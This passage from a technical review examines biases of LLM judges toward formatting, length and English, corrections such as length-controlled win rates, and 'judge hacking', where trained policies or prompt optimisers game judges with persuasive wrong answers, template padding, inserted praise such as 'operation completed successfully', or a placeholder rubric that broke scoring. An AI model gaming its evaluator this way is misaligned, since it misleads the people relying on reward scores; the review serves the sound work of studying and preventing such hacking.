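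Suppose two answers are equally good, but one has bullet points, and the judge's bias toward bullet points adds *c* = 0.1 to that answer's log-odds of winning. That answer wins 52.5% of the time, which would hardly affect a leaderboard. But Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) show in *BA-DPO* that if DPO treats this bias as quality, the ideal policy's odds of using the feature are multiplied by *e*^(*c*/β). With β at 0.1, a policy that used bullet points half the time would come to use them 73% of the time.

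Ferrara and colleagues also simulated annotators who favoured answers signed with certain names. On pairs that differed only in the name, one favoured group of names won about 67% of the time. DPO raised a small Qwen policy's probability of using those names from 52% to 99%. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports a similar effect for formatting, with DPO increasing a policy's use of lists and bold text even when the researchers had added no biased examples to the reward model's training data.

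### How five judges treat formatting and length

Soumik measured these preferences while comparing nine ways of running an LLM judge. The nine were a plain prompt, a rubric, step-by-step reasoning, swapping the answer order, a reference answer, a majority vote within one model, a majority vote across model families, and two combinations. The tests used 400 pairs from MT-Bench, 200 from LLMBar and 375 new pairs designed to expose particular biases.

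To test formatting, Soumik wrote the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold text. The judges saw all 50 pairs in both orders. Like Soumik's position scores, the preference scores in the table are the share of verdicts for the first option minus the share for the second. All figures are for the plain prompt.

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Accuracy when the longer answer is more complete |
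|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Headings and lists can make an answer easier to use, so preferring markdown isn't necessarily a bias. Soumik and a volunteer therefore chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% for GPT-4o. Two readers give only a rough estimate of human taste, but Gemini's rate is far outside the margin of error.

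Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for mathematics and factual questions but showed no overall preference in creative writing. Training on its verdicts would therefore push a policy towards headings and lists mainly in technical answers, where they are most likely to help.

Soumik used two kinds of pairs to separate length from completeness. In 50 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded a short answer from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. A judge that assesses only content should declare a tie or prefer the shorter version. In another 25 pairs, the shorter version was a full answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was more complete. A judge that favors length alone would choose the longer answer in both tests. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o chose it consistently only when it was more complete, so they must have detected the missing content.

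Claude's score of −0.12 reflects a net difference of only six verdicts, which could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that Claude has no strong preference for length than that it prefers concise answers. The first test was also imperfect, because 16 of the "expanded" answers were shorter than the originals.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that length had almost no effect on the verdicts of 21 judges, including these five. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. But ordinary answers also differ in quality, which can hide a preference for length. The danger in training is that a policy can add words without adding content, and Soumik's expanded answers are closer to that case.

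### The strategy that agreed best with people

The most successful of the nine strategies, called Combined Budget, has three steps:

1. The prompt asks the judge to reason step by step and to give scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning.
2. The judge writes its scores and reasoning, along with a separate verdict of A, B or tie. The program uses this verdict and doesn't add up the scores.
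3. The judge repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, and the program counts any disagreement as a tie.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, this strategy matched the human label on 71.0% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with 63.5% for the plain prompt, and cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 58.0% to 69.5% and Llama from 65.0% to 69.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o changed by less than one point. Some of Flash's gain may come from calling more pairs ties. Its share of ties rose from 4% to 16%, and people labelled 24% of the pairs as ties. The strategy did badly on LLMBar's adversarial pairs with some judges, lowering Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%.

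Better agreement with people did not mean less bias. Under Combined Budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown hardly changed, at 0.74, and Claude's rose to 0.73. The preference for longer answers increased in four of the five judges, including GPT-4o (from −0.04 to 0.28) and Claude (from −0.12 to 0.14). Such biases may be acceptable in a benchmark, where overall accuracy matters most. In training, a judge that makes slightly more errors may be safer if those errors don't all favour the same feature.

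Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced the preference for markdown to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude. None of the strategies consistently reduced the preference for length.

### Answers in different languages

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages. The judges chose between the correct option and a wrong one. In some tests, both options were in the same language, and in others, only one was in English. The prompt included an instruction to ignore the language of the answers.

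When both options were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some did little better than guessing. The gaps were wider in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering.

Zhou and colleagues measured judges' preference for English in pairs with one option in English and the other in another language. They calculated it as a judge's accuracy when the English option was correct minus its accuracy when the other option was correct. If a judge is right 85% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second, its preference is 20 points. Most judges favoured English when the question was in English, but they differed when it was in another language. Aya Expanse still favoured English for almost every language, while M-Prometheus favoured the language of the question.

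Familiarity, a suspected cause of self-preference, explains only part of this. For M-Prometheus, the correlation between its preference and the difference in the options' perplexity was between −0.3 and −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Adding language as a predictor helped most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. Familiarity may explain somewhat more than these figures suggest, because GPT-4.1 had to rewrite the options before the researchers could measure perplexity, which added noise.

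Two outputs from one policy are usually in the same language, so a judge's preference for English will rarely affect which one it picks. Judges' low accuracy in Swahili and Yoruba is a bigger problem for self-comparison, because a policy would learn from much noisier verdicts in those languages.

### Is length a bias or part of quality?

Removing the whole effect of length assumes that length never makes an answer better. Verdicts alone can't test that assumption. Suppose judges choose the longer of two otherwise similar answers 73% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1. The verdicts would be the same whether the extra length added 1 to real quality, the judges shared a bias of 1, or each contributed half.

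Ferrara and colleagues prove that comparisons can show whether one annotator favours length more than another does, but not how much of their shared preference for length is justified. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help. People also tend to choose longer answers. In MultiPref, a collection of human preferences, an answer at least 1.5 times as long as its rival won about 73% of the time. The longer answers may have been better, or people may have favoured length itself. To separate these explanations, researchers need outside evidence, such as pairs in which they know the extra words are padding.

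### Length-controlled win rates

The best-known correction is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit this formula to a judge's verdicts on a model and a baseline:

P(model wins) = σ( *m* + *d* + φ · tanh(Δ*L*/*s*) )

Here *m* is the model's general advantage over the baseline, *d* is an adjustment for the particular instruction, and Δ*L* is the difference in length, which is divided by its standard deviation *s*. The tanh function makes very large differences count for little more than moderately large ones. Setting Δ*L* to zero estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. If *m* + *d* is −0.2 and the length term is 0.6, the model wins 60% of comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate is 45%.

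Controlling for length makes a benchmark much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told a version of GPT-4 to be either concise or detailed, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correction can create a new loophole, though. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%, because the formula attributed the losses to the answers' short length. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. The correction can also lower the score of a model whose answers are longer because they include necessary steps. Since it adjusts the win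 rate after judging, it doesn't stop a policy from learning to write longer answers during training.

### Length terms in the reward

Some methods account for length during training by including it in the reward. Cao and colleagues give the largest reward to the shortest winning output, while *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each reward by a factor that depends on length.

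Adding a length term to the reward can reverse the judge's decision when quality rewards are close. Suppose four answers have quality rewards of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, and the worst one gets a bonus of 0.08 for being short. Its reward becomes 0.88, the highest of the four. The average also rises from 0.83 to 0.85, so training now discourages the answer with 0.84, although its reward hasn't changed. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, applied Li and colleagues' method to stored groups of answers and found that 11.7% of advantages changed sign on average. When they first reduced the quality rewards to two levels, only 0.3% did.

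Their remedy calculates the advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus only to answers that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average for such answers. The bonus is smaller when these answers differ clearly in quality. With an LLM judge supplying the quality rewards, this shortened a Qwen3-4B policy's answers by 29%, while its average benchmark score hardly changed, from 24.50 to 24.48. But the method depends on the judge's assessment of quality, so if the judge gives a padded answer a high reward, training will still encourage it.

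Penalizing length can also create other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized a small Llama model for each token during training. Its answers became shorter, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty caused neither problem.

### Matching lengths and modelling the bias

Another approach is to learn only from pairs of similar length. SERL does something similar when it ignores a win if the two answers differ too much in length. This prevents training from rewarding length directly, but it also removes examples that could teach the policy when a longer answer is worthwhile. For example, a win may not count if the answer needed an extra paragraph to explain a crucial exception.

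BA-DPO keeps all the pairs and adds a bias term to the DPO loss when one answer is much longer than the other. Pairs of similar length have no such term, so they affect only the policy's estimate of quality. On MultiPref, ordinary DPO made a small Qwen policy's answers 96 tokens longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. R-DPO, which uses a length penalty, removed 77% of it but overcorrected, making the policy implicitly prefer shorter answers. At its published strength, the penalty cut answers to 138 tokens and increased the use of markdown.

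Half of the preference for length may or may not be the right amount to remove. BA-DPO starts with no bias term, and training sets the split of that preference between bias and quality. Because the verdicts don't determine the split, Ferrara and colleagues call the choice normative.

### Telling the judge to ignore padding

The easiest countermeasure is to add a warning to the rubric against rewarding padding. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar warning on mathematics problems with known answers. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

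| Judge | No warning | Warning about length | Second pass to check for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

The warning made almost no difference. Having the judge critique its first verdict for bias and then decide again worked better, especially for Gemma, but it requires extra calls. The results for formatting were similar. Because these problems have correct answers, the experiment can't show whether either method would make a judge too harsh on an essay that needs to be long.

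Soumik's two kinds of length pairs make it possible to check for that error. Under Combined Budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for longer answers fell from 0.40 to 0.32, but its accuracy when the longer answer was more complete also fell, from 100% to 88%. The drop in accuracy amounts to only three of 25 pairs and may be due to chance, but with the first test alone, the change would have appeared to be an improvement.

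## What optimisation does to a judge's errors

Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers the policy writes. Answers the judge accepts become more common, even if they are wrong, so answers that benefit from a rare mistake by the judge can become most of the policy's output. This is called *judge hacking*, where the policy learns to produce answers the judge accepts without getting better at the task.

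### How a rare error becomes a common one

Suppose a policy answers factual questions, and its reward *r* is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. If training maximises this reward minus β times the KL penalty, the ideal policy's probability for each answer is proportional to the starting probability times *e*^(*r*/β). A smaller β means stronger optimisation. The table shows how the mix of answers changes in an invented example.

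| Kind of answer | Judge accepts | Share at the start | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 50% | 85% | 55% | 1% |
| Plainly wrong | 10% | 48% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Wrong but persuasive | 95% | 2% | 15% | 45% | 99% |

At the start, the judge assesses 83% of the answers correctly. Mild optimisation helps because it removes the plainly wrong answers. Stronger optimisation then replaces correct answers with persuasive wrong ones, because the judge accepts those slightly more often. With β at 0.02, the judge assesses only 6% of the policy's answers correctly, although the judge hasn't changed. Its acceptance rate rises throughout, from 47% to 95%, so the drop in accuracy isn't visible in the reward curve.

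A real policy may never find the persuasive answers, or may take a long time to learn them. Experiments are needed to show how far this happens in practice.

### A test with known answers

School mathematics suits such an experiment because the correct answers are known. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K problems. The policy wrote eight solutions to each problem. The judge received the problem and one solution, without the reference answer, and output "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the final answer was correct. A program converted the judge's preference for "yes" over "no" into a reward for GRPO.

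Wang tested 12 combinations of judge and policy for 150 to 250 steps each, with frozen judges and no KL penalty, and measured accuracy on 200 separate problems.

The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded it. But mean accuracy did not rise by more than 0.04 in any combination at any checkpoint, and 0.04 is about the measurement error. The table shows seven of the combinations. AUC is the probability that, before training, the judge gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

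| Judge | Policy | AUC | Acceptance, start to step 150 | Accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.61 → 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
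| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |

Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward to test whether the judges had caused the poor results. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054, so it could have improved with a better signal. The smaller policy's accuracy rose by only 0.022, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the judges isn't evidence against them. However, its accuracy fell steeply under the weakest judges and didn't collapse with the true answers, which is evidence against those judges.

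The combination closest to self-judging pairs the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a judge of the same size and family. It most resembles a policy learning from a frozen copy of itself, although the judge was the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 and the policy was the base version after fine-tuning on 2,000 solutions. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.78 to 0.99, while the policy's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.43. Late in training, the judge accepted 98% of wrong answers. Accuracy had risen by 0.037 at step 40, so stopping then would have avoided the later decline but gained little.

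The wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, not strings of odd symbols. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it.

Accuracy on the training samples can also mislead developers by overstating how much a policy has learned. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's samples went from 51% correct to 74%, but its accuracy on the separate problems, which Wang measured by having it always choose its most probable next token, hardly improved. At step 50, the policy was mainly giving its usual answer more consistently. The same thing happened early in training on true answers, so it isn't itself a sign of judge hacking.

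Wang also describes a 2026 study by Chenyu Zhou in which Qwen3 policies were trained through self-play on the same kind of problem. There too, the judge's pass rate rose while accuracy stayed flat, and judges from other model families also missed the errors.

### What predicted the depth of the failure

Wang measured the depth of judge hacking by the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, with a threshold set so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers:

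*h* = (*F* − *F*₀) / (1 − *F*₀)

*F*₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts at the start, and *F* is the share it accepts later. An *h* of 1 means the judge accepts every wrong answer. For the smaller policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share rose from 0.16 to 0.47, so *h* was about 0.37.

Judges with a higher AUC before training tended to be hacked less deeply. The rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69 over the 12 combinations, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. How steeply correctness rose with the judge's score correlated more strongly with depth in the first eight combinations, but a blind test on three new judges was inconclusive about which measure predicts depth better. Larger judges were hacked less deeply than smaller ones in the same family. With the smaller policy, depth was 0.98, 0.82 and 0.37 for Qwen judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion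 parameters. Size didn't predict depth well across families, since depth was 0.67 for Llama's 8-billion-parameter judge and 0.85 for OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter one.

Another theory holds that a larger gap in ability between the judge and the policy delays hacking. Wang chose two pairs of judge-policy combinations to test this, and in both pairs the combination with the larger gap was hacked sooner. The correlation between the gap and depth was only −0.30, with an interval that included zero. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about a weak judge paired with a strong policy.

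The models were small, and each combination had only two to four training runs. The judges gave pointwise yes-or-no verdicts, without reasoning first, on a task with known answers. A larger model that compares two essays might take longer to fail, or its failure might just be harder to notice.

### Open-ended answers

Open-ended tasks have no answer key to expose the failure, so researchers need a second evaluator. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini supplied the reward by checking each response against a rubric. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's responses to questions from a separate benchmark.

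On the medical questions, the two judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy rose together at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

A strict judge and a lenient judge would always give different scores, so the gap alone is weak evidence. The change in direction is better evidence, because a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. It could still mislead if the stronger judge became less reliable as the responses changed, but the responses suggest that this didn't happen. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every response to a scientific question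 ran to the length limit.

Yang and colleagues blame criteria such as "well-organized", which appear in many rubrics. Once the policy finds a template that satisfies such a criterion, the template earns the same reward on every prompt. To counter this, they randomly drop some criteria at each step, dropping the same ones for every response to a prompt. Dropping about half raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on scientific questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. The decline became smaller but didn't stop, and the score on scientific questions still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

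The Qwen Team saw a cruder trick while building *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that predicts what a computer environment will return after an agent acts. An LLM judge scored the predictions, and the model learned to insert praise into them, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt.

The team responded with three changes. It based a tenth of the reward on a program that checks some predictions for correctness. It told the judge to require an exact match wherever the right output is fully determined. It also showed the judge only the prediction, so that praise in the policy's reasoning could have no effect. The report on the model doesn't measure how much each change helped.

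### Agents with fixed weights

Rewriting a prompt can lead to judge hacking even when no model's weights are trained. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems in which one language model rewrites an agent's prompt and another judges the results. In one case, the agent had to find faults in documents and explain them. The rewriting model added an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding faults.

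The same thing can happen when developers tune the judge. Wahi's team adjusted a judge of code quality until it gave the same score as the reference on 80% of 15 software directories. On the full set of 54, it matched the reference on 51.9%. If the 15 are among the 54, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. Part of the drop may come from the reference scores, because engineers had scored only 15 directories and a language model tuned to their scores had scored the rest.

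Four rounds of rewriting the rubric with clearer definitions, extra rules and instructions to verify left agreement on the full set between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than the original prompt. Having the judge write its reasons before its score, rather than after, raised agreement to 51.9%.

An optimiser can also exploit the program around the judge. In an early prototype, it replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could not read the judge's output, so it gave every item a default score of 3. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best. Wahi now lets fixed mechanical checks overrule the LLM judge. Over about fifty rounds of revision, these checks, together with tests of the revised prompts, stopped or reversed 13 changes.

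### Whether comparison within a group helps

Comparison seems likely to offer some protection, since an answer has to beat its rivals and not just reach a high score. The most favourable evidence comes from image generation, where Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found that training on pointwise scores pushed a model towards oversaturated or unnaturally dark pictures while the scores kept rising. Training on win rates within each group avoided both faults. The resulting model also scored 69.5 on a test of how well images match their descriptions, compared with 63.6 for the best pointwise method, and did better on three measures of image quality that none of the methods had trained on.

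Their explanation is that GRPO enlarges tiny differences between scores. But GRPO normalises win rates in the same way, so pairwise comparison helps only if its verdicts are more reliable than the scores. In the main experiment, the pairwise judge was also a different model from the pointwise judges, so some of the benefit may have come from the change of model.

For text, stability is easier to demonstrate than resistance to hacking. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that the variance of the rewards across repeated judgments was 0.016 when a judge ranked a group of answers together and 0.026 when it scored each answer separately. The lower variance means less random noise, but a judge can still make the same error every time.

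Suppose eight answers are equally good, but one contains a phrase that the judge always favours. That answer beats the other seven and gets an advantage of about 2.65, while the others get about −0.38 each, though they are no worse. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) calls this a structural weakness of GRPO, because one undeserved reward shifts the baseline for the whole group. The paper's method assesses each answer in two ways and gives less weight to rewards that the two assessments don't both support.

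Once all eight answers contain the phrase, it gives none of them an advantage, so training no longer pushes the policy to use it or to drop it. If the trick has no natural limit, as with length or self-praise, the answers will keep differing in how much of it they contain, and training will keep rewarding the most extreme.

Win rates also make reward hacking harder to notice. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the win rates in a group always add up to the same total, so the average reward stays at one half whether the policy is improving, standing still or hacking the judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, by contrast, the researchers could compare the training judge's rising score with the stronger judge's falling one.

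Wang's experiment with mathematics shows that relative rewards alone are not enough, because GRPO was already comparing each solution's score with the scores of seven others. Repeating the experiment with pairwise verdicts would test whether the judge does better when it reads the solutions side by side. If one solution gives 31 and another gives 41, the disagreement shows that at least one is wrong and gives the judge a reason to check the sum. There is no such disagreement if both contain the same mistake, which is more likely when they come from the same policy.

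The Qwen Team tried a reward that compared the current policy's predictions with those of its initial version. The judge saw the real output and chose which prediction was closer to it. Training progressed slowly because the reward was only 0 or 1 and the judge's choice became unstable when both predictions were plausible.

### Frozen or updated judges

A policy trained against a fixed judge has unlimited time to find the judge's weaknesses. If the judge changes during training, a higher score may only mean that the standard has become easier to meet. This second problem applies to a policy that judges itself, unless its designers keep a frozen copy as the judge.

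Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, argue for freezing the checks used to judge an agent's work, but only after testing them. Their system turns each task's requirements into repeatable checks, such as recalculating the completion rate in a weekly report from the original data. It tries these checks on examples that should pass, examples with a deliberate error and near misses. It accepts a repair to a check only if the repair fixes a failure without breaking any case the checks already got right. The checks then stay fixed while the agent revises its work and can change only between rounds.

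The agent's average score rose from 89.4 to 91.5 on one set of office-style tasks and from 81.1 to 82.2 on another, though the second gain could be chance. No model's weights changed, so the agent had far less opportunity to exploit the checks than a policy in training would. Language models also labelled the test examples, so a mistake shared by the labels and the checks would go undetected. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can still hack a frozen reward.

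The argument for updating a rubric is that it can become outdated. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a rubric to diagnose an agent's weaknesses and guide changes to its harness. After each round, they added criteria for new faults and set aside criteria for faults that no longer appeared. The table shows average success on unseen tasks in five areas, such as software engineering and mathematics.

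| Method | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Original harness | 44.2% |
| Revised without a rubric | 45.8% |
| Revised with a fixed rubric | 44.4% |
| Revised with an updated rubric | 53.7% |

The fixed rubric was no better than having none, probably because it kept pointing to problems that earlier revisions had solved. But the rubric only guided what to change. The standard for keeping a change, success in a separate set of tasks, stayed the same throughout. The result therefore supports updating the critic while keeping the final test fixed, which is compatible with Feng and colleagues' approach.

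*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model supplies its own training signal. The model is trained as a judge that decides whether a response meets each criterion in a rubric and explains why. A copy of the model then grades the explanation from 0 to 4, and this grade is the reward. After every training step, the copy receives the judge's new weights.

The first design had a shortcut that raised the reward without improving accuracy. When both the judge and the copy answered yes or no, any update that made "yes" more likely in the judge's verdicts also made the copy more likely to approve them. The reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70, while accuracy stayed at 0.73. With a numerical grade instead, the reward rose from 0.48 to 0.66 and accuracy from 0.72 to 0.79. Any system in which the same weights produce and approve the work could have a similar shortcut.

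Even the improved design worked only for a while. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The first row covers the 100 prompts with human-checked labels that the researchers used to decide when to stop.

| Test | Before training | Chosen stopping point | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria, accuracy | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All criteria, accuracy | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Medical conversations, accuracy | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
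| Summaries, correlation with human ratings | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Accuracy on the hard criteria was still rising when the other results had begun to fall, so it would have been a bad guide by itself. Liu and colleagues instead combined the judge's accuracy *A* with the average error *e* in the copy's grades:

*V* = (*A* + 2(1 − *e*)) / 3

The error counts twice because the training algorithm uses differences between grades, and each difference can contain the errors of two grades. *V* peaked near step 130 of 200. The late decline was much smaller for the other two models, one of which had 27 billion parameters.

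When a frozen copy of the original model supplied the rewards, accuracy on the hard criteria reached only 62.7%. With a frozen outside model of 27 billion parameters, it reached 73.1%, nearly as high as with the updated copy. The outside model did better than the updated copy on summaries and on choosing between two answers, and worse on medical conversations. Updating the grader therefore clearly beat freezing it when the frozen grader was no stronger than the judge, but not when the frozen grader was a larger model.

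This loop generated its own rewards but still needed human labels to determine when to stop. Moonshot AI also relies on outside information, updating Kimi K2's critic on tasks with checkable answers. Neither project shows that a policy and its judge can keep improving together without outside information.

The last version a self-improvement loop produces may not be the one to keep. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) treats when to stop and which version to return as separate decisions. It bases both on item-by-item comparisons between the current version and each proposed replacement. On one benchmark where continued revision eventually led to reward hacking, the method stopped before that point and returned an earlier version.

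## When the verdicts can be trusted

A judge can be wrong fairly often and still be useful for training, provided its errors are mostly random, because random errors average out over many comparisons. But if the judge favours a feature that doesn't make answers better, more comparisons only measure that preference more precisely.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose answer *a* would win a share *p* of its comparisons under an error-free judge, and the real judge reverses each verdict at random with probability *e*. The observed win rate is *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*, which rearranges to:

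observed win rate − ½ = (1 − 2*e*) · (*p* − ½)

With *e* at 0.3, the margin over one half shrinks to 0.4 of its true size, so an answer that should win 60% of the time wins 54%. The better answer still wins more often, but the result is harder to tell from chance. The standard error of a win rate over *n* comparisons is about 0.5/√*n*, so the margin reaches twice the standard error after 100 comparisons at a 60% win rate, but only after 625 at 54%. At *e* = 0.5, the margin is zero, and more comparisons don't help.

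If a worse answer wins 55% of the time because it is longer, collecting more comparisons makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. That win rate could be luck after 100 comparisons, but after 10,000 the 95% interval runs from 54% to 56%.

### How much noise training tolerated

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error a training run can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, basic Python problems with three tests each, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. With a chosen probability, they flipped every test result for all attempts at a problem, so the worst attempt looked best. They then scored the trained model using unflipped test results.

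Without noise, training raised the score from 0.487 to 0.890. The average score stayed within one percentage point of 0.890 at every tested noise rate up to 20%. It was 1.4 points lower at 25% noise, 2.0 points lower at 30%, and much lower from 40% upwards. These averages are uncertain. The 95% interval at 20% noise includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. In a smaller trial on graduate-level science questions, with one run per setting, the best score was 0.600 without noise and 0.603 with 30% noise, up from 0.540 before training.

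Arithmetic explains much of this tolerance of noise. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times the correct one, where *p* is now the noise rate. The average therefore has the correct sign as long as *p* is below one half.

An LLM judge usually misjudges particular answers instead of reversing the whole group, which scrambles the order within the group. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the results of individual attempts 10% of the time, the best score averaged 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they flipped whole groups at the same rate. The 0.864 average comes from only two runs. They also drew new errors each time a problem came up in training, so the policy couldn't learn to exploit a consistent error.

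They then replaced the tests with LLM judges, which read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871 and finished at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of the passing results, but more of the small judge's approvals were wrong. With one run per judge, the experiment can't isolate the cause, but it suggests that tolerance of random noise is a poor predictor of tolerance of a real judge's errors.

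### What a model can learn from its own judgment

A policy that judges itself without outside information depends on recognising good answers more reliably than it writes them. Researchers call this difference the *generation–verification gap*. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured it by having models check their own answers and keeping only those they rated highly. A positive gap means the kept answers were more accurate than the model's answers overall.

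The table shows relative gaps, in percent, for the Qwen1.5 family on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

| Model size | Multiple-choice check | Reasoning, then yes or no | Reasoning, then a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −1.62 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| 1.8B | 2.36 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| 4B | 4.55 | 2.26 | 2.14 |
| 7B | 7.46 | 3.98 | 1.84 |
| 14B | −6.09 | 1.79 | 1.69 |
| 32B | −2.30 | 3.07 | 1.84 |
| 72B | 4.61 | 3.43 | 2.47 |

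The smallest model gained nothing from checking its own work. The larger ones all gained when they reasoned first, but the multiple-choice check gave the 7-billion-parameter model the largest gain in the table and made the 14-billion-parameter model worse. The gap therefore depends on the combination of model, task and judging prompt, and a team can't assume it will be positive for its own combination. These results also come from old models on problems with one right answer, so they don't directly measure how well models judge essays.

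*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes how training uses a positive gap. It defines *sharpening* as any process that shifts a model towards answers with a higher *self-reward*, which is the model's own score for an answer, such as the probability it assigns to that answer. This can be done at the time of use, by sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest self-reward, or in advance, by training the model to produce such answers directly. The theory assumes that self-reward rises with quality, and that the model already has the relevant knowledge but has trouble producing the answers it would rate highest.

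Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions and always judges its most common answer to be the best. On 70 questions, that answer is right, and the model gives it half of the time. On the other 30, the most common answer is wrong, and the model gives the right one 30% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 44%. Complete sharpening, which makes the model always give its most common answer, raises this to 70% without any new information. But it now never gives the right answer to the other 30 questions, and another round of self-comparison can't help because the model has no differing answers left to compare.

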